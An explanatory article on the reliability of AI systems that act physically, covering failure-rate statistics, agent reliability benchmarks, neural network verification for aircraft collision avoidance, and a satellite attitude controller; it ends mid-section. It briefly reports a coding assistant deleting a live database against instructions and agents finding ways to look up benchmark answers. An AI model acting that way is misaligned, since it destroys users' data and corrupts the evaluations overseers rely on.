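# Reliability of AI systems that act in the physical world, and the choice of the model inside them

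## What reliability means for a machine that acts, and how it is shown

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis, turn satellites and move robot arms, and general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots have begun to plan what machines do. When such a system makes a mistake, something in the world moves the wrong way, so its reliability concerns both computer science and safety engineering, the older discipline that developed around aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

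Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition assumes an agreed notion of failure, a known pattern of demands and a limited set of operating conditions. An elevator meets all three assumptions, but a general-purpose AI model meets none of them. It can reach the right result by an unsafe route, people can ask it for nearly anything, and the software and data around it keep changing. Much of the work of making an AI-driven machine reliable is narrowing its job and operating conditions until the assumptions hold and failure has a definite meaning.

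### From base model to motor

An agentic system is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no human input at each step. Inside a machine, such a system usually has layers. A base model (also called an underlying or foundation model) is the general-purpose trained model on which a company builds a product. That model, or a separate program, serves as the planner, which breaks a goal into steps. If a household robot is told to clear a table, the steps might be to find the cup, grasp it and carry it to the sink. A controller carries out each step by sending commands to the motors many times a second, correcting them as sensors register how the arm has moved.

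Not every machine has every layer. Some have only a small neural network that does one job, such as holding a satellite's orientation, and some robots use a single model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Where the layers are separate, one can fail while the others work. For example, a controller can accurately carry out a bad plan, or the gripper can slip while the robot is following a good one.

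A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, and the reader can doubt it, check it or ask again. A physical movement takes effect at once and often can't be undone. Movements also have deadlines. At 30 miles per hour a car covers 44 feet every second, so a correct decision to brake that comes a second late may be no better than a wrong one. Often a machine can't retry a failed movement either. A spacecraft has only one chance to land, whereas a program that fails to book a flight can try again.

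Software agents also act, so the border between text and action is not sharp. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database although it had been instructed not to. The more useful distinction is whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect, and there is rarely time for that when a machine is in motion. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but Rabanser and colleagues consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system.

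### What a dependable machine needs

A dependable machine has to behave predictably outside the conditions of its training, allow verification, and leave someone or something able to take over.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. A car trained mostly on data from dry, sunny streets encounters this in the first snow. Nobody can expect it to drive as well in snow, but its passengers need it to behave predictably, for example by slowing down or not setting off.

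Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive checking, that a system meets a stated property in every case the claim covers. Testing checks only a sample of those cases. An electrician can verify a panel of ten switches by trying all 1,024 settings. A car's camera can produce more distinct images than anyone could try, so the makers of a system that uses those images must either prove the property mathematically or test a sample.

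Human override is a person's ability to stop, correct or take over from the system in time to change the outcome. A passenger who has a brake pedal but only half a second's warning has no override in this sense, so a fixed mechanism has to intervene instead.

Safety engineers have standard tools for this. A guard is a separate mechanism, usually built on fixed rules, that limits, blocks or replaces a controller's commands. A microwave oven's door switch, for example, cuts the power whatever the timer's setting. A fallback state is the condition a machine enters when its controller fails or someone switches it off. A lawnmower has a good one, because the blade stops when the user lets go of the handle, but an aircraft in flight has nothing so simple. An operating domain is the stated set of conditions, such as places, weather, speeds and tasks, in which a system's makers intend it to work.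 A rental scooter that runs only in the city centre and below 15 miles per hour has an operating domain of place and speed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A school makes a small one before a swimming trip when it argues that the outing is safe for these pupils at this pool and attaches the swimming certificates and the lifeguards' rota as evidence.

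Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain why a guard can be much simpler than the system it protects. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits using a few measurements of temperature, flow, pressure and nuclear activity, without a detailed picture of the core. A guard suits any job in which checking a result is easier than producing it. Finding a path across a cluttered room may take a large neural network, but a short program can check the path for collisions with known obstacles. Guards can also fail, which creates hazards of its own, and the choice of base model depends a good deal on how far guards can replace trust in the model.

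### How often a machine may fail

The best-known target, from civil aviation, is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this target is less excessive than it looks. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets it has about one chance in ten of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft is likely to carry many such systems. The requirement, as they quote it, excluded software faults, which they thought unreasonable wherever engineers otherwise quantify risk. They also mention a processor for urban trains with a limit of one failure per trillion hours.

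Road traffic sets a looser standard. The transportation research group TRIP counts 36,640 deaths on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, in *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, as Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026). NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), ranks that rate as the second-lowest in the country's history.

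A rate of 1.02 means one death per 98 million miles. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3.3 million hours of driving, or about 300 times as often as the aviation target allows. The two figures measure different things, because the road total includes drunk driving and the deaths of motorcyclists and pedestrians, while the aviation target covers failures of an onboard system. Matching human drivers might not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an estimate that a death caused by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver.

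### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a run would be a surprise, and can count anything below one chance in twenty as surprising. That gives the equation

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

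p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A robot that has set down 300 glasses without breaking any has shown a breakage rate below about 1%.

For the aviation target, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to log them, and a thousand aircraft would need about 340 years. Showing that a car's death rate is no worse than the current American rate takes about 294 million miles without a death. If the public wants a car 100 times safer than that, the distance rises to 29 billion miles.

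These are best cases. A single failure during the trial raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The trials also have to resemble real use, so a million miles on empty desert roads don't support a claim about driving in a city. The system has to stay the same throughout. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so the only way to regain confidence after a repair is another long run without failure. Makers who update their software every few weeks never complete such a run, unless they can show that the evidence from earlier versions still applies.

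Failure rates also compound within a single task. If each action succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, 100 actions in a row all succeed with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete the whole sequence 99% of the time, the machine needs a success rate per action of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%. Failures must therefore fall a hundredfold, from one in 100 actions to one in 10,000, and by the rule of three it takes 30,000 actions without a failure to show this. Failures with a shared cause, such as a dirty lens, cluster in the same runs, so more runs finish without a failure than the formula predicts. A robot that can recover from a failure, for example by picking up a dropped cup, also does better than the formula predicts. The formula is a fair guide for tasks that allow no second try.

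### Why testing alone falls short

Engineers worked out what this means for software in the early 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of one failure in a billion were the immediate trigger for their earlier paper. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA's Langley Research Center, treats a program as a black box that takes inputs and returns right or wrong outputs. If each input causes a failure with probability p, and K inputs arrive per unit of time, the chance of at least one failure by time t is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

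The target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours and implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. With one unit on test, the average wait for a failure would be 1.14 million years. Testing ten units at once would shorten it to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would shorten it to 114 years. To meet this target, a program that reads its inputs ten times a second, as a flight control system does, can fail on at most about three inputs in a quadrillion.

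Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program and its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves many rare ones. In some big systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

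Using two separately written programs does not solve the problem, because their failures may not be independent. If each program failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low rates, and the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini review show a much smaller gain than independence would give. An input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for the other. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards a common-cause failure, and such failures can arise in many ways in AI systems. For example, a guard that relies on the same camera as the model it checks will miss whatever the camera misses.

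Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without failure, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. After a thousand such hours, for example, the observer should give even odds on a thousand more. To expect a billion hours without failure, the observer must either watch the program run that long or have other strong reasons to expect it.

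Evidence from other sources is weaker than one would like. If a developer has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, the same style of reasoning gives an 11-in-12 chance of success with the next, and that assumes the next project resembles the others. Proofs can contain errors and, more fundamentally, they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the world. In their analysis, combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

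Extremely reliable software may exist, but nobody can establish its reliability by trying it out beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements, even though the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis (automatic inspection of program text) and testing. The software-related accidents came from faults in the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

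Aviation's record depends on engineers understanding how their programs work in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby judge seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Without that understanding, developers fall back on random testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and similar methods that treat the model as a black box, the situation described in the 1993 arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend placing high-assurance guards around a learned component. In their view, moving from everyday to critical reliability requires different methods rather than more effort with the usual ones.

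*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the argument to self-driving cars. Safer cars have fewer fatal crashes, so evidence of their safety accumulates more slowly. The study used the American death rate of 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse, its developers would need 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of driving for 100 cars that run day and night at 25 miles per hour. Real cars will have fatal crashes, though, which increases the mileage needed. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, takes 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

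Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. A developer needs 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that its cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement. It can therefore have evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries long before it has evidence about deaths.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should number only 100. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles take 14 years. The objection is valid but limited. A commercial fleet such as Waymo's driverless taxis does gather miles in service, but only after release, when passengers and pedestrians already bear the risk. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion concerned what developers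 can show before release. They proposed pilot programmes, simulation and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

### Reliability apart from accuracy

Agents run by today's general-purpose models fail often enough to measure. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, circulated a first draft of their study in February 2026 and published a corrected version at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year. They start by noting that the usual measure, accuracy, is the share of tasks an agent completes and doesn't show whether its failures are predictable. Two agents may both complete 60% of their tasks, but if one always fails at the same tasks and the other fails at random, the owner can only avoid assigning the first agent tasks it will fail.

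They therefore score agents on four dimensions borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether its performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual success. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows. Twelve metrics measure these dimensions. Outcome consistency is scored as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time.

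The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web browsing and file handling, and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, gave the agents' tools a 20% chance of failing, changed data formats, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

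Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0%. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 out of 1. The average excludes safety so that good scores on the other measures cannot hide a rare disaster.

| Dimension | What the metric captures | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
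| Consistency | Same outcome over repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool failures | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after rewording of the instruction | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Match between confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Higher confidence on successes than on failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |

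The agents coped better with broken tools than with a reworded request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the greater number of ways a large model can solve a task. For machines, the most troubling row is the one on telling successes from failures, where the most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scored 0.54, hardly better than chance. A robot that should stop and call for help when it is likely to fail cannot rely on a signal that weak. In recent models, confidence matches the average success rate more closely, but this does not show whether the task in hand is likely to fail.

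Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, while τ-bench, which allows fewer actions, showed moderate progress. Reliability does seem to have improved less than capability, but the conclusion probably overstates the difference. The agent that failed five tasks in six still scored 0.69 for reliability, partly because steady failure counts as consistency, so the scale leaves little room to show improvement. The most reliable agent was 58% closer to a perfect score than the least reliable one, and the corresponding figure for accuracy was 76%.

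The formula in the February draft also mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed at all. This error produced the range of 30% to 75% for consistent outcomes that the early accounts repeat. The researchers corrected it and closed several ways for agents to look up GAIA's answers. The general trend held after both changes.

In *New Paper* (2026), an essay on the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that high enough accuracy would in principle make a system reliable, and they put the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work at 99.9% to 99.999%. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line projection from their data, which would reach perfect reliability in three years.

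Neither benchmark involves a physical machine, and neither could reveal rare failures. Even an agent that passed all 825 of its runs on GAIA would only have shown a failure rate below about 0.4%, assuming repeated runs of the same task are independent. The top of the essay's range, 99.999%, is still low by the standards of transport. A machine that does one task an hour at that reliability fails once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often as aviation allows for catastrophes. Such a machine would meet the aviation target only if its guards and fallback states let no more than one in 10,000 of those failures become catastrophic.

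## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving what a neural network will do

Testing cannot show that a failure is as rare as aviation requires, but when a neural network is small, engineers can sometimes prove that it will never make a particular mistake. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers replaced its very large table of instructions with small neural networks, then had to show that the networks would not give dangerous advice.

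### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of an impending midair collision. ACAS X is a newer family of systems for which engineers compute the best advice in advance, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, stores its advice in a lookup table.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the table, which has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For every combination of inputs, the table holds a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per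 second, and a strong turn either way at 3 degrees per second.

The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that neural networks trained to imitate the table performed as well as the table in simulation, and that several small networks ran about as fast as the table lookups. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of separation, 45 in all. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs, has 300 neurons in six hidden layers, and outputs five scores. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

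Methods other than neural networks can also shrink the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's logic as tables of several gigabytes and proposes replacing them with a compact graph of yes-or-no tests.

A program can check every entry in a table because the number of entries is finite, but a network also produces outputs for all the points in between, and one of those could be wrong. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient for a network. By the rule of three, that many encounters without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about one in 500,000, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

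### How a proof works

Each hidden neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs the sum; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. Engineers call this function a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and write it as ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 3, and two neurons:

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − 1)

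The output is y = a − b. Suppose y is a steering command, and the engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.2.

They can start by bounding a and b. Since x is at most 3, a lies between 0 and 3. Since x − 1 lies between −2 and 2, b lies between 0 and 2. The largest a minus the smallest b is 3 − 0 = 3, and the smallest a minus the largest b is 0 − 2 = −2, so y lies between −2 and 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. No input gives both a = 3, which requires x = 3, and b = 0, which requires x to be 1 or less.

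The remedy is to split the problem into cases according to which neurons are on. Within each case, the network is a linear formula.

| Neuron a | Neuron b | Inputs in this case | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | x, so between 0 and 1 |
| on | on | 1 to 3 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| off | on | none | case cannot occur |

The output never exceeds 1, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the engineers had required an output of at most 0.8, they would have found a counterexample in the second row, such as x = 0.9, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

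Two neurons give four cases, ten give 1,024, and the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network give about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large family of problems, including many logic puzzles and scheduling tasks, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Practical tools work because they avoid most of the splits. If x ran only from 1.5 to 3, both neurons would always be on, so neither would need splitting. The Reluplex program searches for an input that violates the property, using an extended version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It lets the values of some neurons break the ReLU rule, then repairs them, and splits a neuron into cases only when repeated repairs fail. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons often tightened the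 bounds enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

Today's leading tools also get better bounds by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x, which preserves the connection between neurons that share an input. In the example, a is never more than 0.75(x + 1) and b is never less than 0.75(x − 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives y ≤ 1.5 without any splitting. This is still above 1.2, but a single split on b finishes the proof, so the tool examines two cases instead of four.

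### What Reluplex found in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties in 171 checks, each of which asked whether one network obeys one property.

| Property | Proved | False | Unfinished | Time for finished checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
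| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 hours |
| Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 hours |
| Six further properties, each on one network | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 hours |

The finished checks took about ten days of computing, including 50 hours for one of them. Reluplex was still a large advance. On eight simpler checks with a four-hour limit, it finished all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of five existing solvers finished three.

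The 35 failures in the second row were harmless. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided this was acceptable, so the fault was in the property rather than the networks. The remaining failure was real. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or report no conflict. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

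The proofs cover less than their descriptions suggest. The property about an approaching intruder applies at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. At those speeds they pass or collide within a second, so the proof rules out a gross error but does not show whether the aircraft could still avoid a collision. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed. It monitored the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

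### What verification tools can handle now

Researchers compare their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report eleven in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108 without a wrong verdict. Developers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

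ACAS Xu is now an easy test. The competition applies the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for 186 checks in total. Three tools settled every check within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for most of them. Reluplex had settled all the single-network properties except one, that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. α,β-CROWN showed that this property is false by finding a violating input in 0.37 seconds.

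In total, the tools proved 139 of the ACAS Xu checks and refuted 47. All but two of the refuted checks fall into two groups. Thirty-nine concern the property that the researchers had already judged too strict. The other six concern a property that Katz and colleagues had not applied to the networks being checked, which handle encounters with at least a minute left before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

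The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). α,β-CROWN completed all 18 checks on it. Each check tested whether limited changes to a single photograph, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528, could alter its label. These checks cover only individual photographs, so they don't show that VGG16 labels photographs correctly in general.

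The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain more complicated operations than a ReLU, and straight lines fit those operations less closely. The competition included two small image transformers of about 70,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 checks on them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But ACT returned ten incorrect results elsewhere, and the designers of this test had removed nearly all the false properties, so a wrong claim of proof would go unnoticed. Networks that recognise road signs were harder still. No tool proved any property in the 45 checks on them, and the best tool found counterexamples for 36.

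A few researchers have started applying related methods to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test of whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, predicts the same next word when the numbers that represent the prompt change very slightly. At a change of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. It uses a safety multiplier, which the researchers set at 2 because 1.5 had produced some wrong certificates. Because the multiplier was chosen through trials, the result is weaker than a proof.

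A model with 7 billion parameters, a modest size for a general-purpose model, is about 50 times as large as VGG16 and about 100,000 times as large as the transformers in the competition. Models that control robots directly can also have billions of parameters, and no current tool can verify them as a whole. Tools have improved greatly since 2017, so they will be able to verify larger models. But the proofs fall even further short in what they cover than in model size, because even on VGG16 each proof covers only images close to one particular image.

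The tools can be wrong. α,β-CROWN returned one incorrect result in 2026, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94. Many tools also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a property that holds by a very small margin in the proof may fail on the actual hardware. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

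### Proving something about the aircraft as well

Two aircraft can collide even if each piece of advice looks sensible, because every turn changes the inputs to the next decision. To rule out a collision, a proof has to cover both the network and the motion of the two aircraft over time. Katz and colleagues left this for later work. They pointed to earlier research on a table-based ACAS X controller, in which researchers had looked for regions where no collision can occur, and suggested combining that approach with their own.

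Proofs of this combined kind exist for small systems. One VNN-COMP test concerns a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy. If this quantity falls at every step, the drone must settle into its target position. Two tools resolved all 80 checks, proving 68 and refuting 12. However, the test replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, and the proof applies to that approximation.

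Another test covers common control tasks whose state can be described with two to six numbers. The aim is to prove that a system starting in a safe region never leaves it. Three tools settled all 12 checks, and six of the results were proofs. A car in traffic has a far larger state because it includes the position and speed of everyone nearby, and nobody has exact equations for what a pedestrian will do.

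### Writing down what "safe" means

A proof also needs a formal statement of the property, and faster computers would not remove this obstacle. Writing one is relatively easy for ACAS Xu because the inputs are five physical quantities, and "straight ahead" becomes a range of angles. Even so, the researchers wrote one property that was wrong, and the networks' correct behavior violated it. The software-related accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby describe also stemmed from faulty requirements, which a proof does not protect against.

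Verification is harder when the network's input is a camera image. Nobody has a formula that picks out all the images containing a pedestrian, so researchers verify narrower properties. In one VNN-COMP test, for robots that recognise objects indoors, tools must determine whether the label stays the same when the camera moves slightly. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 checks, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre.

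A different approach replaces the camera with a second neural network, which generates an image from a few numbers. In a test based on an aircraft that taxis by camera, these numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values for changes in the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 checks. Their proofs cover only the images the generator can produce, and a real runway may look different.

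The limits of these proofs are clearest in language. A test called safeNLP covers the classification of questions to a chatbot, including whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists. Verification tools then checked whether the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. They settled all 1,080 checks, proving that it does in 418 and that it does not in 662. But a user may choose a wording that falls outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

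For a household robot told to tidy a kitchen, engineers can state some requirements exactly, such as a maximum arm speed or grip force, and a simple guard can enforce them without any proof about the model. Other requirements, such as leaving a knife out of a child's reach or recognising that a pan is still hot, are much harder to write as formulas. Engineers therefore tend to depend least on the model for the requirements that are easiest to verify.

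### How aviation regulators treat machine learning

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on its first proposed rules for AI in aviation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says they respond to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and should maintain aviation's current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes them as independent of the technology used, with provisions on transparency and human oversight. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations in *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

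The stated aim is to prepare for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", terms that describe systems that help a person or work alongside one. Neither term seems to cover an unmanned aircraft that makes a turn on a network's advice with nobody able to intervene.

Industry has begun with uses that leave more time for human review, such as estimating how long a component will last. A maintenance crew can use the estimate to plan an inspection, and can still examine the part before anyone relies on the number. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed a set of networks that make these estimates to VNN-COMP. The properties to be checked include a limit on how far the estimate may move when sensor readings change slightly. Seven tools settled all 62 checks, proving 45 and refuting 17. Collins expects certification authorities to require rigorous verification before they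 approve machine learning for safety-critical functions.

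## Satellites steered by neural networks: from simulation to orbit

The neural networks that have steered spacecraft are about as small as those in ACAS Xu, but their developers have relied on simulation and guards instead of proofs. The best-documented example is LeLaR (from the German for "learning attitude control"), which turned the satellite InnoCube on 30 October 2025. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe it in *LeLaR* as the first AI-based controller to orient a satellite in orbit. An earlier project on a European Space Agency satellite had a similar aim, but its engineers ran the full AI control loop only in simulation and on the ground.

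### The task

A satellite's attitude is its orientation in space. InnoCube, which the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin, weighs 4.2 kilograms and orbits at about 520 kilometres. It changes its attitude with three reaction wheels, small flywheels set at right angles to each other. When a motor spins a wheel one way, the satellite turns the other way, because their combined angular momentum stays the same. It also has magnetorquers, electromagnets that turn it much more weakly by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field.

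Most satellites could control where they point with a short formula. InnoCube's standard controller, called a proportional-derivative controller, applies a torque that grows with the pointing error and a braking torque that grows with the speed of rotation. Engineers have to tune such a formula for each spacecraft, and it can work poorly if their model of the spacecraft is wrong. Djebko and colleagues wanted to know whether a neural network could learn to control the pointing instead.

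The network receives 39 numbers once a second. These are its last command and measures of the pointing error, rotation, wheel speeds and magnetic field, mostly for both the current and previous second. It returns three torque commands, one for each wheel. It has 192 neurons in three hidden layers, compared with 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network, and takes up about 105 kilobytes.

### Learning in a simulator

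The network learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A simulated satellite starts in a random attitude, the network issues commands, and a program scores the result of each command. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring commands more likely.

The score depends mainly on 1 − cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle the satellite still has to turn. The network earns the largest reward when this value is below 0.000038, which means θ is less than about 1 degree. It earns a smaller reward for reducing the angle, and loses points for increasing it or spinning the satellite fast. The developers later added a penalty for abrupt changes of command, because they expected the network might otherwise collect reward by switching back and forth between extreme commands.

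A satellite can't learn this way in orbit, because the last phase of training alone took a billion steps, or about 32 years of flight at one step per second. All the training therefore took place in simulation. A network trained in simulation can come to depend on details that hold only in the simulator, and so behave differently in the world. Engineers call this difference the simulation-to-reality gap.

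The usual remedy is to vary the simulator so that the network can't rely on any single detail. Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's moments of inertia (its resistance to turning) by up to 15% on each axis, although their final estimates differed from the original design figures by at most 2.5%. They recorded the sensor noise of a ground copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber and raised it by 20%. The simulated satellite could start with a spin of up to 5 degrees per second on each axis, and its system for cancelling its own magnetism could be off by up to 25%. Training the network to produce commands that work across all these ranges protects against errors in the properties the developers varied, and perhaps against some other errors.

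After the launch, the developers also used data from the satellite to refine their estimates of its inertia, its magnetism and the error in its gyroscope.

### What was different in orbit

InnoCube was more magnetic than expected, and for safety reasons the operators cancelled a plan to compensate by using both sets of magnetorquers. The 25% margin was wide enough to cover this.

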